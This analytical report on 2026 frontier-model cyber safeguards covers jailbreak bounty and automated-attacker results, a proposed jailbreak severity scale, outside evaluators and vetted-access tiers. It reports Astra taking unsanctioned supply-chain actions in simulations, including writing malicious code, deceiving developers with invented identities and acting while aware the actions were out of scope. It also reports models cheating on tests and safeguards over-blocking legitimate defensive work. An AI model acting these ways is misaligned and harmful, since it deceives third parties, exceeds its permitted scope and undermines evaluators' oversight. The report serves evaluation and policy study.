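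The testers looked for universal jailbreaks and for narrow ones, which unlock only a specific harmful task. Anthropic wanted the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but didn't expect them to prevent every jailbreak.

Anthropic ran a bounty programme with Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI systems. It also brought in specialist companies, including Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, and built an automated attacker that could go back and try again after being blocked. The UK's AISI did its own testing.

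| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one jailbreak, about five more seeking a universal one | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
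| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | None |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some multi-step attacks |
| Automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |

In its June statement, Anthropic said that testing had totaled thousands of hours and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. This is impressive, but the public bounty, the largest effort with a published figure, targeted a different model. Its participants also couldn't automate their attacks through direct access to the model, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked.

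AISI's result is the least reassuring. Within hours, its testers had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. They couldn't reliably get the model to complete a long task, but they were still improving the method when Anthropic released Fable 5. AISI cautioned that these results were interim and that the time taken did not measure the strength of the safeguards. Even so, the claim of "no universal jailbreak" was true at launch partly because long tasks were harder to jailbreak than single questions.

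The automated attacker gives the clearest comparison between models. It completed 57% of the tasks against Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards, and 5% against Fable 5. SC Media quotes Anthropic's caveat that most of the tasks were simple, sometimes just encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic tasks.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, the testers obtained a working exploit by also using a weaker model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well alone. Giving the weaker model the same tasks without Fable 5.1's help would test whether that is right.

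Anthropic's main claim for Fable 5.1 is that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This is weaker than claiming to have found no universal jailbreak, because a universal jailbreak that is very hard to discover might not count as critical.

### What Astra's refusal rate leaves out

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% confidence intervals are far apart (88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol), so chance doesn't explain the difference.

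The choice of prompts probably explains some of the difference between Astra and Sol. OpenAI had attacking models write prompts designed to break its earlier models, which put Sol at a disadvantage. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which is a good check on whether Astra learned to resist more than a few familiar tricks. But this also suggests that Astra had already trained against the kind of attacker that wrote the other half.

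OpenAI also ran the test on the model alone, without classifiers or account checks, so the remaining 8.5% does not measure the share of attacks that would work on the public product. It also does not measure the chance that a determined attacker eventually succeeds, since an attacker can keep changing the prompt. OpenAI tests this separately, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt within a set limit. Astra did better on this test than earlier models.

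A refusal rate also doesn't measure how often a model turns away honest users, since a model could score 100% by refusing everything. OpenAI notes that some of the high scores its smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, gets on jailbreak tests may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

OpenAI's tests of the complete system are more informative. It replayed old jailbreaks to see whether its fixes still worked, then tried systematic variations, because a fix that stops one prompt may not stop a similar one. None of these old jailbreaks or variations produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench. OpenAI also ran an automated search for new jailbreaks and found some that got the system to help develop exploits. It added protections against these and was still testing them when it published the system card.

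The automated attackers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which made weaknesses easier for them to find than for an outsider. One part of this work used computing equivalent to an estimated 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for human effort.

Four private companies also tested Astra, and could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI first checked whether a jailbreak unlocked anything that its policies forbid. If it did, OpenAI measured how well the model could still write exploits, because a jailbreak can make a model less capable. The companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. These criteria are sensible for serious attacks, but a report should also count the jailbreaks that don't meet them, since attackers may be able to improve them.

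### A proposed severity scale

Developers have no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks need an urgent response, and governments have no agreed way to decide when to act. Anthropic has been drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (Informational) through Low, Medium and High to CJS-4 (Critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

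Assessors give a jailbreak points on four criteria and add them up. The total sets a minimum level, which they can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick fix. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, they stop scoring and rate it CJS-0.

In one hypothetical finding, a prompt posted online gets a model to point out well-known flaws that free scanners already detect. In another, specialists work for months on a technique that makes a model write expert-level exploits for many kinds of software on the first try. They report the technique confidentially to the developer.

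| Criterion | What it measures | Public prompt | Specialists' technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None | Highest score |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Several | Very many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn it into an attack | Easy | Easy |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain it | Already public | Very hard |
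| Severity | | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-3 |

If someone published the specialists' technique, it would score highly on every criterion and become Critical. The lower score for a secret technique helps a developer decide what to fix first, but the developer can't be sure that nobody else has found the technique.

Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. A rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

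Anthropic uses the scale, but it is not yet an industry standard. Anthropic calls the version it published after Fable 5's return in July 2026 an "early draft", and that still appears to be the latest. It applied the scale's four criteria in Fable 5.1's system card in September. OpenAI said the same month that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system, but it judged Astra's jailbreaks by its own method.

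Anthropic's system for rating jailbreaks also has competitors. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10, with 40% of the weight based on how many developers and models a technique affects. A jailbreak that works on every company's models but reveals only common knowledge would get points under 0DIN's system but none under Anthropic's. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, is developing a broader system for rating flaws in AI.

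Resilient Cyber, written by a founding member of the OWASP project, argues that an independent body should run the scale because companies would otherwise grade failures in their own products. This is a fair concern, particularly if governments start using the ratings to decide whether a model stays on sale. Resilient Cyber also points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on a model that controls important computer systems than on a customer service chatbot. Anthropic's four criteria don't directly account for this difference.

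### Complaints about over-blocking

Defenders complain that the safeguards block ordinary security work. When Resilient Cyber's author asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, the request triggered the model's classifier and Opus 4.8 took over. Anthropic acknowledges that many users find the safeguards too broad.

OpenAI reports that Astra, with its standard safeguards, completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check a reported flaw. For vetted users, who face fewer blocks, it completed 92%. So the standard safeguards stop nearly all of this work, for defenders as well as attackers.

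Both developers describe the extra blocking as a temporary downside of releasing powerful models safely. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some work that seems unrelated to security, and promised to keep adjusting them. Anthropic has already made some changes, and Fable 5.1 blocks far less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, though still more than Claude Opus 5.

These replies are reasonable for exploit writing, where a mistake could help an attacker and vetted access offers defenders an alternative. They are less convincing for work that developers consider harmless. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign, yet in July safeguards on commercial models kept Hugging Face from using those models to study its attack logs. Someone dealing with a break-in may not have time to apply for vetted access.

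## Testing by government institutes and outside evaluators

Developers produce most of the published evidence about their own models and decide whether it is strong enough to support a release. Outside testers can check that evidence and sometimes find things the developer missed. How much they can add depends mainly on what the developer lets them see and how soon.

### What an outside tester needs

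Testers need access before launch for their results to affect the release decision, and they need to test the version that will be released. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says the dispute over whether GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview arose partly because some benchmark scores came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

Testers really need two versions: one with reduced safeguards, to measure the model's ability, and one with the finished safeguards that customers will face.

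Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. It found little misbehaviour, but Astra's reasoning often included remarks about being tested. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

Testers also need enough computing power. AISI gives models up to 100 million tokens for an attack on a simulated network, and even that was probably too little to show Mythos Preview's full ability.

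Some of the information useful for testing is secret. Developers hold the model's raw reasoning and the rules their classifiers follow, while governments know more about how hostile states attack. Testers also need to be free to report what they find publicly. A private warning can help the developer, but nobody else can tell whether the developer acted on it.

| Need | CAISI | AISI | Private evaluators |
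|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | Agreements with five developers | Voluntary arrangements with several developers | Case by case |
| Reduced safeguards | Frequently | For some tests | For some tests |
| Time | No published figures | About two days in the longer test of Fable 5's final safeguards | Three days for Apollo on Astra; a month for METR's pilot in early 2026 |
| Computing budget | Anthropic has promised a "significant" allocation | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Developers supply tokens to METR |
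| Secrets | Can test in classified environments | Has seen Astra's raw reasoning | METR has seen raw reasoning and unpublished documents |
| Freedom to report | Has published few evaluations | Publishes its own findings | Developers can often redact, and some can ask for delays |

### CAISI's agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the older partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's new instructions and the government's AI plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The president issued Executive Order 14409 in June.

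The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where the government could try a model on attack methods or systems it would not describe to a company, which no private evaluator can do alone.

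By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released. NIST did not list them, and only a few are public. AISI's publications list includes assessments it conducted with its US counterpart of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. CAISI has also published evaluations of other Chinese models. The main chapters of Astra's system card include results from AISI and several private evaluators, but none from CAISI. CAISI may well have tested Astra, but readers can't tell from the card.

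It makes sense to withhold results that would help attackers, but it is harder to justify withholding basic facts, such as which version CAISI tested, how long it had for testing, and whether the developer changed anything afterwards.

### AISI's simulated networks

AISI's best-known test is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", imitates a site with industrial control systems.

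These results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never completed; 16 steps on average | Never completed |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Never completed |
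| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never completed |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

AISI initially credited GPT-5.5 with two completions, the figure in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Either way, ten attempts is a small sample. If two models each had a true success rate of 50%, their results over ten attempts would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The gap between 3 and 6 is therefore weak evidence on its own. The later version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence that it had improved. The first version got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that range, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

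AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company, because its test networks have no defenders and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI is building test networks with active defences.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of every eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. The size of the difference is uncertain because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

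Some successes may also come from shortcuts. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, according to a July post. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in the study, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get around the rules. Testers therefore need to review what a model did as well as count its successes.

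### Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks

AISI's published work on Astra mostly concerns what the model does without permission. Before the release, AISI built a new test based on recent cases in which models had carried out supply-chain attacks, tampering with software that other people rely on. It gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in an environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the response to every action, so Astra could not reach any real system.

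OpenAI's system card for Astra reports that the model went beyond its task and took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It wrote malicious code for open-source projects, invented identities to deceive developers, and made honest contributions first to win their trust. The instructions for the 499 runs did not specify whether the internet was off limits. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

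Astra often considered in its reasoning whether an action was within scope, and then took it anyway. It also often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. But other companies' models have wrongly concluded that nothing was real in real incidents, and AISI was still investigating the question when OpenAI published the card.

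Although many of OpenAI's tests support its claim that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This result is particularly useful because OpenAI's own decoy test had found no such behaviour. OpenAI planted its decoys inside the test environment, whereas AISI's simulated targets were outside projects on the internet. Astra's restraint towards the decoys evidently did not extend to the outside projects.

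AISI also examined whether people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning, but didn't have enough time to finish the tests on long tasks. In long simulated cyber runs, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. AISI had intended to use such summaries to monitor its own cyber tests, so poor access to them could make outside testing less safe as well as less informative.

### Evaluators inside the companies

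Placing evaluators inside the company is one way to avoid short testing windows. METR tried a limited version of this in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report covers the risk that AI agents inside these companies act against their developers' wishes.

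On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the METR team's reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems), and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

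Giving companies some power to redact is reasonable, since a report might otherwise reveal an unpatched flaw or a weakness in a classifier. But a company could also use that power to remove whatever embarrasses it. METR's pilot report sensibly guards against this by stating that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Delaying a report by a few weeks could move a warning from before a launch to after it, so the terms should also set a maximum delay and require the assessor to tell the company's decision-makers about its findings immediately.

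### Effects on releases

Fable 5's recall in June is the clearest case of an outside finding changing a release, including who had access, when they had it, and what the safeguards blocked. The US government issued its directive after learning of Amazon's jailbreak report, and Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier.

Amazon's finding was also fairly minor. After launch, its researchers got the model to write code demonstrating one exploit, but Anthropic reports that all eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. CAISI then tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

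In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. These flaws put the product's users at risk, so the repair is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to signs that a model was too dangerous to release.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report may have led to changes in the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of the report containing five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated review. The section concerned automated AI research, not hacking, and METR did not describe the revision as a change to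 any model's release.

No public case shows an outside tester delaying or stopping the launch of a frontier model because of its cyber abilities. AISI's testers were still improving a jailbreak when Anthropic released Fable 5. OpenAI published AISI's supply-chain results on the day it released Astra, but did not link any change in safeguards or timing to them. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical based on its own investigation. The embedded assessors arrived too late to affect Astra's release, and no public case yet shows them changing a later one.

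Outside testing may still have had an effect, because a developer may fix a problem before launch without announcing it. NIST lists voluntary product improvements as one purpose of CAISI's agreements. Developers could easily show any effect by listing the serious outside findings in each system card, with the date they received each one and what they changed in response.

### How independent the testers are

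Developers can refuse to give testers access, or offer too little for it to be useful, but some have cooperated. OpenAI has given outside evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4, and in June 2026 Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access, technical staff and computing power. Anthropic's promise applies to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and it sets no minimum testing period. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Until such a law exists, the most careful developers will probably receive the most scrutiny.

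When a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can fairly answer complaints about short testing windows by pointing out that testing continues after launch, because it can still add a classifier or withdraw the model. This reply is much weaker for stolen or open weights. Longer tests before launch would delay defenders' access to the model, but embedded assessors could reduce the delay by starting during training.

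For METR at least, relying on companies for access is a bigger problem than money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and tokens. But an evaluator that needs a company's cooperation for its next project has a reason to avoid conflict with that company. METR has assessed DeepSeek models without the company's involvement, but outsiders can't assess a closed model before release unless its developer cooperates. CAISI also needs developers' cooperation, though it doesn't depend on them for income. It is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government, which could make it awkward for CAISI to publish a damaging result.

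A tester's freedom to choose its own tests matters at least as much as its funding. AISI learned something new about Astra because it designed a different test from OpenAI's. The agreed scope for OpenAI's embedded assessors should therefore be broad enough for them to investigate problems the company did not expect.

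## Choosing who gets access and when

Even when a developer knows what its model can do and how well the safeguards hold, it still has to decide who may use the model. It needs different evidence for each wider group of users.

### From internal use to general release

| Option | Example | What the developer should be able to show first |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Astra in August 2026 | The weights are secure, and monitors can stop the model if it exceeds its instructions |
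| Selected partners | Mythos Preview | Each partner looks after important software, can repair it, and protects its accounts |
| Vetted users | Mythos 5.2, GPT-5.6-Cyber | The checks work on thousands of strangers, and monitoring catches misuse after approval |
| General release with cyber abilities blocked | Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | The safeguards have withstood expert attackers, and the developer can repair them quickly |
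| General release without such blocks | Claude Opus 4.6 | The model adds little to what attackers can already do |

A developer relies mostly on knowing the users when it gives access to a few partners, and almost entirely on safeguards when it releases a model to the public. Poor results in jailbreak tests are therefore a reason to hold back a public release, but not necessarily a partner programme. Partner access also carries risks that these tests don't measure, such as a partner's contractor sharing a password.

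Developers can stage internal access too. After new Astra models passed their alignment evaluation, OpenAI restricted their use for a period before offering them more widely to its staff as coding agents.

### Anthropic: one model under two names

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with roughly 50 partners, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), though early press reports said about 40. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Many of these organisations work in power, water, healthcare and communications, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access.

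Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose the first few, because fixing a widely used program protects all its users. But Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools, and Glasswing reached about 200.

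At the time of this announcement, Anthropic still knew of no safeguards strong enough for a public release. Seven days later, it released Fable 5 with safeguards it called "robust enough for a general release". The last tests may have finished that week, but Anthropic did not say which result had changed its judgement.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data. A good enough jailbreak of Fable 5 would therefore give an attacker something close to Mythos 5. When only partners had Mythos Preview, there was no public version to jailbreak.

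In August, Anthropic added an option between partner access and public access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning product, Claude Security, that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns only findings and suggested patches. The customer can't ask the model for an exploit, which removes much of the risk. But a list of serious flaws is still useful to an attacker, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own.

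Vetted access to Mythos became available in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all including Mythos 5.1. The programme had previously covered only the Opus and Sonnet models.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November and are again one model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that it blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks alone can't confirm this, since a classifier can block less by becoming either more accurate or more lenient.

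### OpenAI: from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI started with vetted users rather than a short list of partners. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) announced fewer restrictions for people who had verified their identity, and more permissive models by invitation. OpenAI moved early partly because it expected other capable models, some open-weight, to be widely available soon.

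In April, a week after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted companies and researchers. This was a version of its main model trained to refuse security work less often. OpenAI also planned to expand Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Tech Brew's *Calculated risks*. Its model was probably weaker than Mythos Preview, but OpenAI was giving it to many more people. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) defends this choice, arguing against limiting such systems to "a very small number of approved partners" because attackers will not wait.

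OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the present two tiers on 10 August. Daybreak Blue removed the outer classifiers from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI measured how often each set-up completed advanced requests, such as developing an exploit chain or bypassing a log-in:

- Sol with standard safeguards: 1.5%
- Sol with Daybreak Blue: 2.0%
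- the older GPT-5.5-Cyber: 57.3%
- GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red: 95.0%

Blue made almost no difference here because removing the classifiers left Sol's trained refusals in place. Blue was meant for ordinary defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches. The permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, wasn't better at everything. It did worse than Sol at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes partly to its shorter reports.

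OpenAI also released Astra in stages in September. It planned to give the model's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first, then extend access through Daybreak Blue. On 3 September it released the model itself to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the phased rollout was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities first. A few days is very little time for that, and the lasting restrictions on what the public version would do mattered more.

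Access through Blue has widened less than OpenAI suggested. By the end of November, Astra refused fewer requests from Blue users only in workspaces or organisations that OpenAI had also approved for Red. Blue has no effect on GPT-6.2 Astra, where users need Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model, requires separate approval in addition to Red.

The table gives the terms for both companies at the start of December 2026. Anthropic's come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

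| Tier | Who may apply | Work it is meant for | Strongest models with fewer blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids | Mythos 5.2 |
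| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-6 Cyber if separately approved |

Anthropic gives independent researchers better access than OpenAI does. It offers them its strongest model with some of the blocks removed. OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for Red, so most independent researchers have to use GPT-6.2 Astra with the same safeguards as everyone else.

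Google uses its framework, which also applies to its Gemini 4 models, to determine whether it may release a model. A developer running a tiered programme also has to decide which users get which abilities.

### How vetting works

An individual who applies to Anthropic for access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it must also prove that it does red-team work. A testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A company's in-house team needs evidence of its security programme and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

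Applicants also formally attest that they have certain protections in place. For Red Team Access, these include phishing-resistant log-ins, background checks, and access keys that expire within a week. After approval, Anthropic normally keeps the users' data so that people can review suspicious activity. Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

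None of these measures establishes what a person intends to do. An ID check confirms a name, and credit for finding a vulnerability confirms skill, which a dishonest expert also has. People can easily lie in an attestation, though it gives the developer clear grounds for removing someone. Monitoring can catch a change in behaviour, but an authorised attack on a client's network looks much like an unauthorised one.

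Vetting failures matter more as a programme grows. If one approved member in a thousand is malicious, a programme with 50 members has about a 5% chance of including one, while a programme with 10,000 will have about ten.

An honest member's account can also end up in the wrong hands, as happened in April when an outside group reached Mythos Preview with help from someone at an Anthropic contractor. Several of the newer rules reduce this risk:

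- Anthropic counts users in its two higher tiers, and an organisation that exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console loses access in every workspace until it is back under.
- From 15 December 2026, Anthropic's Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived access keys.
- OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September.
- Programs can call GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key is of little use elsewhere.

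### Defenders who are left out

A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still get Anthropic's Red Team Access, but it needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, and recent evidence of client work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but in early December Red Team decisions were taking longer because of demand. Security teams are therefore better off applying before they have an emergency.

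Foreign defenders may be refused access because of where they operate. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for turning an organisation down, including its legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

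These worries are reasonable, because a government that can order a company to share its account gets access to the model without stealing anything. But a hospital in such a country won't get the same help as one in Ohio with finding weaknesses in its own network, although it will benefit from patches to the software that both often run.

Intermediaries can help some organisations that lack direct access. In its April plan, OpenAI proposed reaching small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through security companies and government-supported programmes. Anthropic allows approved firms to use the model on a client's behalf, provided the client receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. This suits organisations that have no security staff but can afford the service.

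### What a delay buys

The main argument for restricting access to a model is that it gives defenders a head start. Suppose, for example, that a new model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software. Its developer gives it only to partners, and each week maintainers patch 4% of the flaws that remain. After *n* weeks, 1,000 × 0.96ⁿ flaws are left, which is about 613 after 12 weeks and 375 after 24. Maintainers patch about 387 flaws in the first 12 weeks and about 238 in the next 12, because they patch slightly fewer each week.

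Now suppose a rival releases an equally capable model without effective safeguards in week 16. About 520 flaws are still open, and attackers can start using the rival's model to look for them. If the first developer waits until week 24, maintainers will patch another 145, but holding the model back no longer makes those flaws harder for attackers to find.

Waiting could even do harm. If a general release in week 16 brought in enough defenders to raise the patching rate to 6% a week, about 317 flaws would remain in week 24 instead of 375.

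Rivals are rarely exactly equal, however. According to Anthropic, an unnamed security firm found that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. If the same were true in the example, the rival would miss about 87 of the 520 flaws open in week 16, and maintainers would patch 24 of those by week 24. That benefit is much smaller than the one from the earlier weeks.

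The patching rate may be the most optimistic assumption in the example. By November, Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. If defenders patched 1% of the remaining flaws each week, 786 of the 1,000 would still be open after 24 weeks. A developer that delays a release to help defenders should therefore help pay for repairs. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security, and OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to defenders in February.

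A head start with one model doesn't fully carry over to the next, because a stronger model lets people find more flaws. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round of work on Firefox had left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1.

Developers can't know when a rival will match their model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The Next Web calls the head start a reasonable but unfalsifiable bet, because nobody can prove that a developer ended the delay at the right moment. Even without proof that the date was right, a developer could publish how many of the known flaws had patches when it widened access. If that number had hardly changed for two months, the delay was probably no longer helping much.

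### Disputes over restricted access

People who want earlier releases often argue that only a model's added risk, or uplift, should count. In a similar argument, about 100 security researchers wrote in an open letter that the US restriction on Fable 5 kept the best models from defenders without removing any real risk. Anthropic's use of Opus 4.8 as a substitute follows the same logic. Anyone could already use Opus 4.8, so the added cyber risk from Fable comes mainly from requests that get past the classifiers.

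Added risk is the right thing to measure, but it is easy to underestimate. When a new model is compared with existing ones, a rival behind strong safeguards should count for less than an open-weight model, because it is less available to most attackers. The comparison also has to cover the right ability. In spring 2026, for example, cheap models could find some of the same flaws as Mythos Preview but were far worse at exploiting them. Timing can also hide added risk, since two developers that release similar models in the same week can each claim that their own adds no risk.

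Restricted access also gives an advantage to the firms that a developer chooses. They can repair their own products first, and some can sell services that use the model. The Next Web, citing Axios, lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that may build OpenAI's cyber models into products and services. A small competitor outside the programme has to use a weaker tool. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security products, so they may be deciding on access for their own competitors. In April, OpenAI objected to limiting access to small circles of partners, but in September it released its own strongest model first to a limited set of organisations.

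A browser maker can issue a patch that protects all of the browser's users, which most other companies can't do. This justifies early access for those who maintain important software, but it is a weaker reason to favour companies that mainly resell the model's abilities. Anthropic publishes detailed criteria and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which helps, but an outside appeal would be fairer because Anthropic also judges the second application.

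Some critics suspect that companies call their models "too dangerous to release" as a form of advertising. Tech Brew pointed out that OpenAI had made a similar claim about GPT-2 in 2019, but also thought the fears of spam and fake news had proved well founded. Companies do benefit from the attention such warnings attract, but that doesn't make the danger less real. Outside tests have supported much of what Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits.

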